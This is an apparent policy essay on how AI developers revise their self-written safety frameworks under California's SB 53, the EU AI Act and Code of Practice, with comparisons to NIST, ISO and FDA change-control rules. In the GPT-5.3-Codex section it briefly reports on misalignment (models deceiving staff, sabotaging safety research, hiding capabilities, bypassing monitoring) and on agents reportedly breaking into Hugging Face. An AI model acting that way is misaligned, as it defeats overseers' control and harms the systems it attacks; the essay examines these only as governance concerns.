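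Numbers can also become outdated, as Anthropic argued when it removed its sixfold buffer. A benchmark can become too easy, and developers can train models to do well on it without making them safer. A company that believes its figure has become misleading should be free to replace it.

Both companies, however, could have kept a number while adopting a better criterion. xAI could have kept its honesty limit as a minimum, or lowered it, while adding a judgement about every other risk. Google DeepMind could have kept "2x" as an example and 2020 to 2024 as the baseline while narrowing the threshold to severe dangers. It had another opportunity in version 3.1, which expanded the description of the assessment process but left the wording on "historical rates" unchanged.

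## Laws that hold developers to frameworks they can rewrite

Since 1 January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to sue a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. State law requires each large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, but lets the developer amend it. The European Union has a similar arrangement under a code of practice. These rules add the consequence that the voluntary commitments lacked, though each developer still writes most of its own obligations.

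### Fixed and moving references

A law that refers to an outside document can adopt the text as it stood on a given date or follow whatever text is current. Suppose a building code requires sprinklers that meet the 2020 edition of an industry standard. If the industry body relaxes its standard in 2024, builders must still meet the 2020 edition until lawmakers change the reference. If the code instead refers to the standard "as amended", the 2024 change loosens the builders' duty immediately, without a vote by lawmakers.

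A fixed reference goes out of date, a serious drawback in a field where tests can become useless within months. A moving reference keeps up, but it lets whoever amends the document change what the law requires. That is easier to accept when the document's author is independent of those who must comply. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical essay from the watchdog group The Midas Project, compares developers' frameworks with American accounting standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit, writes those standards under the oversight of a federal regulator, so public companies do not write the rules for their own audits.

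California's SB 53 also holds developers to the current text, but the developer writes that text, so the law's requirements change when the developer revises it. OpenAI, for example, wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that its framework "remains a living document".

xAI's honesty limit shows the difference this makes. In August 2025 the company published a rule against deploying a model that lied at least half the time on the MASK benchmark. About a week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force. If xAI had released the same model in March 2026, and this was the framework it relied on to comply with SB 53, the Attorney General could have asked a court to decide whether that excuse was good enough. By July, xAI had removed the limit, and the release would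 have raised no such question. A reference fixed at January 2026 would have preserved the limit, along with its weakness as a test.

SB 53 sets a minimum standard for federal incident-reporting rules that developers may follow in place of California's, but no comparable minimum for a developer's own framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The office may let them follow a federal reporting rule instead, but only if that rule is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If the federal rule later falls below that standard, the office must withdraw its approval.

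### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must have a framework if their annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The framework must address catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

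The developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks from using its models internally. The statute sets few requirements for the approach itself. A developer could describe its approach to outside assessors by writing that it will hire them whenever its leadership finds that useful. If it writes instead that outsiders will test every new model, it must do that or amend the text.

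The framework also affects when a developer must publish a transparency report. A report is due by the time the developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. It must summarise the risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps the developer took to fulfil its framework. But the framework describes how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

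A dispute about Google shows why that judgement matters. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also conducted further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start. The timing and scores make that plausible but do not prove it, and outsiders could not check which model was in use.

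Developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

### How SB 53 treats a revision

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The law controls revision mainly through a justification duty, which requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

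The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that SB 53 does not define "material modification". A developer could judge each edit against the framework as a whole and decide that removing one reviewer or lengthening one deadline is too small to be material. Both edits would be material under Zhu's definition, which is based on whether an edit changes a particular commitment.

SB 53 requires a developer to give reasons for revising its framework, but not to list the changes. A developer might justify a revision with forty material changes in a paragraph about making the framework clearer and more flexible, without mentioning most of them. A proposed enumeration duty would require the developer to list them. SB 53 also does not require the reasons to be good or an official to approve them, so a developer may weaken any commitment as long as it explains why.

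The 30-day deadline for publishing changes creates a further difficulty. If a developer deleted a requirement on 1 March, released a model on 2 March that would have broken it, and published the new text on 30 March, outsiders would spend four weeks comparing the model with a superseded framework. The developer could argue that it had complied with the current text and met the publication deadline. The Attorney General could answer that the law requires a developer to publish the framework it complies with, so the developer cannot rely on an unpublished version. The statute does not settle which argument is right. Anthropic's former promise to publish every change before it took effect would have avoided the problem.

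The duty has so far shown little sign of making developers' accounts more complete. Zhu compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect. Developers' accounts omitted or only partly identified 60% of the material changes in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. Eight revisions are far too few to show what the law did. One of the five later revisions was version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a different document. Without that revision, the later figure is still 67% (102 of 153 changes).

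### Breaches, false statements and penalties

SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A separate rule prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or whether the developer has followed its framework. Only the second rule has an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely misreads its own framework may therefore avoid a penalty for misleading the public, but it can still be penalised for any breach of the framework.

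Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so the total penalty for one neglected safeguard could depend on whether a court counts it once or once for every model that lacked it. A public finding that a company broke its safety rules might also hurt it more than the fine.

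An earlier draft of the law, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have required yearly third-party compliance audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no such requirement, so the Attorney General must rely on published reports, outside critics and employees to discover breaches.

Employees may be the best source of information because they can see test results and decisions that the public cannot. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law by their employer. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Late amendments to the bill removed contractors from these protections, although developers may use contractors for some of the same work.

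### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate that they do this. Companies that sign its safety chapter must maintain a framework and follow the Code's rules for updating it. Zhu summarises these rules, and the table compares them with California's. The AI Office in the table is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

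| Subject | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every twelve months |
| Account of a change | Justification for a material modification | Changelog stating how and why the framework changed |
| Recipient and deadline | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days |
| Enforcement | Civil action by the Attorney General | The European Commission, through the AI Act |
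| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Explaining "how and why" a framework changed takes more than a justification, although a vague changelog might be enough. Because the AI Office receives each update, it can compare the versions itself and ask about anything the changelog omits. The public may see less than it does in California, where SB 53 requires developers to publish the framework itself, subject to redactions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, commits the developer to publishing summaries "as necessary".

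The Code also limits what a developer can remove. METR's template always includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, because these are the Code's four specified risks. This probably explains why OpenAI covered manipulation in its legal framework of May 2026, a year after removing persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. Signatories must also keep their frameworks "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. A developer that weakened its framework while others strengthened theirs could fall below that standard without breaking any promise of its own. The standard would give much less protection if the whole industry loosened its frameworks at the same time.

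Within those limits, developers have considerable freedom. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe the risk levels and safeguards in the template, so developers may adopt others. METR also warns that it does not believe the template reduces risk to an acceptable level, so a framework can apparently be well drafted for compliance without being good safety policy. Even the changelog was easy to miss, since METR's August 2025 version of the template had no section for one and the November version did.

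The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. These duties are separate from the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times the largest penalty for a single violation in California.

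The larger difference is in what the regulator can argue. California's Attorney General has to show that a developer failed to follow its framework, made a forbidden statement, or failed to publish or report something. The European Commission can also argue that a developer followed its framework but still failed to control systemic risk, because the AI Act imposes that duty whatever the framework says. A developer that deletes a safeguard from its framework therefore removes the basis for a breach claim in California, but it may still have to explain to the Commission how it controls the risk without that safeguard.

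### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as Gallagher notes. The legal news site Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the act would take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives a second state an interest in whether developers follow frameworks they write themselves.

Illinois requires audits, but SB 53 as enacted does not. An audit can reveal a breach that a company has not disclosed. But an auditor can only check the company against the framework in force, and Gallagher argues that auditing will achieve little if the standards lack substance.

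Federal law could override all of these state rules. On 20 March 2026, the White House published recommendations that called for pre-empting state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. The recommendations do not displace state law by themselves, so SB 53's duties depend on what Congress enacts. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If Congress followed the recommendations as written, the frameworks would become largely voluntary again in the United States, while the EU's duties would remain.

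### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the release's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company said this was the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the warning levels on all three of the company's cyber evaluations.

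Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported on 10 February that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards its framework required at that level. These safeguards protect against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

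The disputed words are in a table in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. In the row for High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, without mentioning autonomy. But the neighbouring column, on risks, describes models that could bypass OpenAI's monitoring or isolation "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines this capability as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to cause a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

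In the system card, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that indirect tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported this judgement, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

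OpenAI's reading has some basis in the table. The risk column describes two dangers, more capable attackers and a model that evades OpenAI's controls. Misuse safeguards address the first, and misalignment safeguards address the second. Since OpenAI describes the second danger only in combination with autonomy, it is reasonable to think the matching safeguard is for autonomous models.

The critics' reading fits the wording of the requirement better. OpenAI wrote in one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and could have added autonomy as another. A different table in the framework already suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. If the cyber requirement covered only autonomous models, it would largely repeat that entry. OpenAI could reply that the other table lists only "potential" responses, and that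 the cyber requirement makes one of them mandatory. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written before the dispute, supports a position between the two. It concluded that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, but found the role of autonomy unclear. It also noted that OpenAI could cite a lack of autonomous capability as one argument that a model was safe. On this view, the requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI might have satisfied it by convincingly documenting that the model could not act alone for long enough to do severe harm.

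The evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy was thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for this capability and had relied on substitutes. It also reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, had seen the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Working persistently on an assigned task is different from carrying out an attack without direction, but this finding makes a lack of autonomy harder to assume. OpenAI treated the model as High on the capability it could measure better because it could not rule out that rating, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

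In any case, OpenAI could not easily claim that it had met the misalignment standard. It monitored internal use of the model and thought the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring did not happen in real time, so it could not prevent harm. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

The dispute is also about whether OpenAI in effect revised its framework. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Instead, the company explained its intended meaning in the system card and promised to make it explicit in future versions of the framework. If the explanation only restated what the framework already meant, OpenAI had no modification to justify under SB 53, but if it narrowed the requirement, OpenAI had changed a commitment without amending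 the framework. OpenAI appears not to have issued a new version by December, so the wording the critics relied on remained in place.

On the wording alone, the critics have the better case, although OpenAI's reading is not absurd. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Doing the same with frameworks would encourage developers to write them clearly, but a California court might not do so, because a framework is not a contract.

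California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny to Nolan that there was an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether the company had the same safeguards in place. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) still described the February allegation as disputed by OpenAI, not as an official finding. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were seeking answers about the Hugging Face breach. The breach is separate from the Codex allegation, and only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53.

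### Microsoft's longer review interval

A law that punishes a company for breaking its promises, but not for making weak ones, gives it a reason to promise less. A month after SB 53 took effect, Microsoft moved from six-monthly to yearly discussions of its framework, citing alignment with regulation. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code required the change, because a company that reviews its framework twice a year complies with both.

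Under SB 53, promising a review every six months creates a risk that promising a yearly one does not. If two developers each review their frameworks once a year, only the one that promised two reviews has broken its framework. A careful lawyer might advise that developer to delete the extra promise. Microsoft did not give this as its reason, and it may have wanted a single review cycle for all its regulators. One thorough review can also be more useful than two hurried ones.

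The law may still have benefited the public, because the weaker commitment could be more dependable than the old one. Nobody could fine Microsoft in 2025 for missing a six-monthly discussion, but a missed yearly review can now lead to a penalty. However, if Microsoft had kept the six-monthly promise in the framework it uses for SB 53, that promise would have become enforceable too.

The rest of the revision was mixed. Zhu counted 21 material changes, of which nine weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and eight were additions. Microsoft's six-item changelog fully identified three of the changes, partly identified five and omitted 13, making it the least complete among the developers that published one. A company can cite regulation as a reason for revising its framework without listing most of the changes.

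### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under the law, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. By that account, Anthropic's more detailed promises are in the voluntary policy, which California cannot enforce as a framework.

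Anthropic made its largest revision in February 2026, when it removed the duty to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published its reasons the same day. But if only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, the law did not require Anthropic to give reasons, and a later breach of the old pause commitment would not have led to a penalty for breaking its framework.

SB 53 requires each developer to publish "a" frontier AI framework, and Anthropic has identified the document it uses for that purpose. This weakens the argument that the Responsible Scaling Policy counts as well, although the policy fits the law's definition of a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The rule on misleading statements is more clearly relevant, because it covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document. If Anthropic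 claimed to have followed its voluntary policy when it knew it had not, the separate compliance framework would be no defence.

It is reasonable to have two documents, because a company may write more ambitiously and admit failures more readily in a policy that does not expose it to fines. Holden Karnofsky said the old Responsible Scaling Policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Legal penalties would probably add to that pressure. OpenAI also wrote a separate legal framework in May 2026, after the Codex dispute, so a similar dispute today might depend on that document rather than the Preparedness Framework. The drawback is that it is now unclear whether the law enforces either company's most demanding policy.

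Anthropic's rules for revising its compliance framework go beyond what SB 53 requires. The company promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, while the statute requires only the new text and a justification. But Zhu found that the changelog described four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the website that hosted them. Readers therefore cannot check the company's list of changes against the old texts. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted information from their published documents for five years, but not to keep superseded frameworks public. Checking whether Anthropic complied with its framework in March 2026 would require a version that the company no longer publishes.

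## How public bodies revise their own AI rules

The leaders of an AI company can usually amend its safety framework themselves. Public bodies also have to revise outdated rules, but they have less freedom in how they do it. The European Union needed eight months and the agreement of two legislative bodies to postpone part of its AI Act. In the United States, a technical agency numbers each version of its guide to AI risk, and the regulator of medical devices approves some changes to AI products years before manufacturers make them.

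### The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act puts many of its heaviest duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Providers must document their systems, control the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. These requirements were to take effect in August 2026 for most uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that timetable and several others.

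| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

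Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, could formally propose the change, which it did in November 2025. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a text. The EU also obtained opinions from its data protection authorities, the European Central Bank, and two committees, one representing economic and social groups and the other representing the regions. The Parliament's president and the Council signed the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

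### Late standards and the case for delay

The AI Act sets its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies are supposed to turn such phrases into technical specifications, called harmonised standards. Companies don't have to use them, but a company that does can presume it meets the matching legal requirement.

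The standards were not ready in time, and the European Commission reported that its consultations had also revealed delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that certify products. It argued that these delays could significantly raise compliance costs. Without a standard, a company might pay for a year of testing and then learn that its national regulator expected a different method. A company selling in several countries might also face regulators who disagreed with one another.

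The lack of certifying bodies was more serious, because a company that needs a certificate cannot comply if nobody can issue one. It affected AI in regulated products and some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. It did not affect most recruitment or credit software, whose providers assess their own compliance. But those uses got a sixteen-month postponement, compared with twelve months for regulated products. The missing standards therefore have to justify most of the delay for recruitment and credit.

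Opponents of delay can point out that job applicants and borrowers will go without the Act's protections for another sixteen months. The public authorities were also partly responsible for the problem they cited. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. If missed deadlines lead to postponement, companies that dislike a rule have less reason to help finish the standards for it, and those that prepared on time have spent money earlier than their competitors.

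The EU also had a milder option, which it had already used for general-purpose models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the developers of those models had duties from August 2025, but that the Commission could not fine them until a year later. Legislators could have treated recruitment software the same way, so that companies had to start managing the risks while regulators did not yet punish honest mistakes about the details.

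The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final law has fixed dates instead, so companies and the public can plan for them and the Commission cannot decide when the rules begin. But the standards could be late again, and legislators would then face the same choice. Legislators asked the Commission, in a recital, to have the supporting measures ready in good time. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but do not create duties by themselves.

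### Systems sold before the new dates

By delaying the start date, the EU also enlarged the group of high-risk systems that are exempt from the duties, an effect that will outlast 2028. Systems on the market before the duties begin have to meet them only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

Suppose a company first sells a program for ranking job applicants in October 2027. The program would have had to meet the requirements from its first day on sale under the original timetable, but it is exempt under the new one. The company can also keep selling new copies, because the European Union applies the date of the first unit to every unit of the same type and model. An employer could therefore buy a copy in 2030 that never had to comply. The main exception is for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

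Companies update software often, so many of these exemptions may not last. But the regulation sets no threshold for a significant design change, and providers now have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

There was a good case for some delay, especially where companies needed certificates that nobody could issue. But that case did not justify the exemption, because legislators could have postponed the duties and kept August 2026 as the cut-off. Any system launched during the delay would then have had to comply when the duties began.

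### What the EU publishes about a revision

The EU documented this revision much better than most developers document theirs. The regulation makes 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act and gives the exact wording of each. Earlier drafts are public too. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets the Commission's proposed wording beside the Parliament's amendments. The Commission's online edition of the Act labels passages as "NEW" or "AMENDED". Readers who want every deletion marked can use Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a redline that the law firm updated three days after the changes took effect.

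Even when the record of a revision is complete, the official summary may not describe the changes frankly. The regulation describes its measures as making compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection". One amendment changes companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies now have to "support the development" of that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. Zhu's method would class this as a weakening. The recital justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones, so readers can compare the reassuring summary with the change and the argument for it.

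The Omnibus also limits weakening in a way that SB 53 does not. By August 2027, the Commission must identify requirements it can relax for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. It may relax them only where those laws protect people at least as well, and only if the overall level of protection does not fall.

### The computing threshold for general-purpose models

The EU can change one important number in the AI Act without the full legislative procedure. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so falls under stricter rules, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires the Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power the legislators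 have given it.

The European Commission says it could change the threshold or add others. It first consults experts, including those from the member states, then sends the act making the change to the Parliament and the Council. They have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect. Either can also revoke the Commission's power, although acts already in force would remain valid. The Parliament and the Council can therefore still block a change, but it no longer needs their active support.

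It is not obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations by using about 1.1 × 10^24, a ninth as many. The new model would be just as dangerous as the old one but far below the threshold.

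Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold. As more companies can afford 10^25 operations, the rule covers models well behind the best. Raising the number would fit the aim of covering only the most advanced models, although it would look like a weakening because it would remove duties from some developers. The choice depends on whether the threshold is meant to track a fixed level of danger or the most advanced models at the time, and the article's reference to the "state of the art" favours the second.

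Most of the pressure on the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarises a statement by independent experts who helped draft the risk-related parts of the EU's Code of Practice. They had a different motive, and recommended a higher threshold as part of a set of changes that included more staff for the AI Office and a focus on cutting-edge capabilities.

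In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 kept the threshold at 10^25.

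The EU passed an amending law without changing the threshold, even though the threshold is easier to revise. A simple revision procedure does not help if nobody has to use it by a particular date. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposed regular review periods, with regulators and expert groups assessing the threshold. Regular reviews would also make it harder to time a change to suit a particular company.

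The Commission can also deal with an outdated threshold by designating a model below it as posing systemic risk, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported that the Commission had appointed 60 independent experts to a Scientific Panel, whose subjects include model classification. Designation suits the occasional small but dangerous model, but it would be slow if the threshold were wrong for dozens of models.

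Article 51 has no transitional rule for developers who relied on the old threshold. If the Commission lowered the threshold, it would have to decide in the delegated act how long developers of newly covered models had to comply.

### NIST's version numbers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which Congress asked for in a 2020 law, is a guide that organisations can use to identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. Companies are not legally required to use it.

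NIST consulted widely on version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework*. It asked for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December, then issued two drafts for written comments and discussed them at workshops. According to the framework's web page, more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, and the feedback is public.

NIST also decided in advance how it would label changes. A major revision changes the first number, from 1.0 to 2.0, while a minor one changes the second, from 1.0 to 1.1. NIST promised to record every change in a version control table. Replacing a file without changing its label, as Meta did in March 2025, would clearly break this rule. But the rule does not define "major", so NIST could label a change as minor even if some users consider it important.

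NIST regularly reviews its AI Risk Management Framework to decide whether it needs an update. It expects to hold a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028. NIST can still revise the text sooner, and this plan does not require it to repeat the consultation of 2021 and 2022 for each revision.

The first major instruction to revise the framework came from the White House. In a section on protecting free speech, the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A government can reasonably decide that its agencies should not give advice on contested political questions, and a company that disagrees may keep managing those risks anyway. But the instruction listed topics to delete before any public review had found the guidance on them wrong or unhelpful. It also affects more than passing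 mentions, since one of the framework's main categories is giving priority to workforce diversity and inclusion when managing AI risks.

The online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) opens with a notice that a revision is in progress, and it lists the topics that the White House told the agency to remove. Readers therefore know which changes to look for in the new version. NIST does not appear to have published it yet, so version 1.0 remains current more than a year after the White House's instruction.

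People who rely on version 1.0 will lose little when NIST replaces it, because they can keep following the old text and cite it by version number. The risk is greater for anyone who refers to the framework without a version number. If a hospital's contract requires its software supplier to follow "the NIST framework", a revision could leave the two sides disagreeing about whether the supplier must still address the deleted topics.

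### ISO's periodic review

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses a more regular procedure. It reviews each of its standards at least every five years, and its member national standards bodies vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for managing AI within an organisation, dates from December 2023, so its first review is due by the end of 2028.

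That is about the same date as NIST's, but the outcome of ISO's review does not depend on a single government. The review also produces a decision even when the text stays the same. OpenAI, by comparison, does not promise to publish the result of its yearly review.

Organisations can pay an independent body to certify that they meet an ISO management standard, and those that are certified need time to adapt when the standard changes. After ISO revised its information security standard in October 2022, certified organisations had three years to switch to the new edition. An overlap that long is practical for management procedures, but in frontier AI a three-year-old threshold could refer to models that nobody uses any more.

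### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a problem similar to that of AI developers. A manufacturer can improve an AI-enabled medical device by retraining it on new data, but a significant change normally needs a new application. Patients might wait months for a better device if the FDA reviewed every update, but without any review of updates, a manufacturer could win approval for one product and gradually replace it with another.

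The agency's answer is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and the FDA approves them along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts, covering the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. The procedure works as follows:

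1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make. They must keep the device within its approved use.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, which sets out the data for retraining, the tests, the results the new version must achieve, and how the manufacturer will introduce the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
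4. It submits the plan as part of its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the two together.
5. When the manufacturer later makes a listed change, it follows the protocol and records the results. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

One example in the guidance is software that monitors a patient's vital signs and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The approved plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the manufacturer achieves that by following the protocol, it can release the update. But if retraining also enables the software to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer must submit a new application to offer that as a feature, because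 the plan did not include prediction.

Suppose the protocol for such a device requires the software to detect at least 95% of emergencies. One retrained version detects 96% and cuts false alarms by a third, so the manufacturer can release it. Another cuts false alarms by two-thirds but detects only 93% of emergencies. Nurses might prefer the quieter version, and the manufacturer might argue that staff respond faster when fewer alarms are false. That could be true, but the manufacturer would have to persuade the FDA before lowering the 95% requirement.

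The manufacturer proposes the plan and has to convince only the FDA, because the agency does not put individual plans out for public comment. Outsiders have more influence over the guidance itself. The FDA issued a draft in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) describes the final version as largely consistent with the draft, with some notable changes. The current edition dates from August 2025, and the agency accepts comments on it at any time.

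*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the FDA's guidance also covers labelling and quality systems, the procedures a manufacturer uses to control and document its work. Hospitals learn from the label that the device may change under a plan, and inspectors can use the manufacturer's records to establish which version was in use on a given day.

### From medical devices to general-purpose models

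The most useful idea in these plans is that the manufacturer sets the pass mark before it knows the result. A company with a finished product and a launch date has a strong incentive to find its test results acceptable. Under an approved plan, it cannot quietly lower the pass mark to fit a result, though it can still misreport the result.

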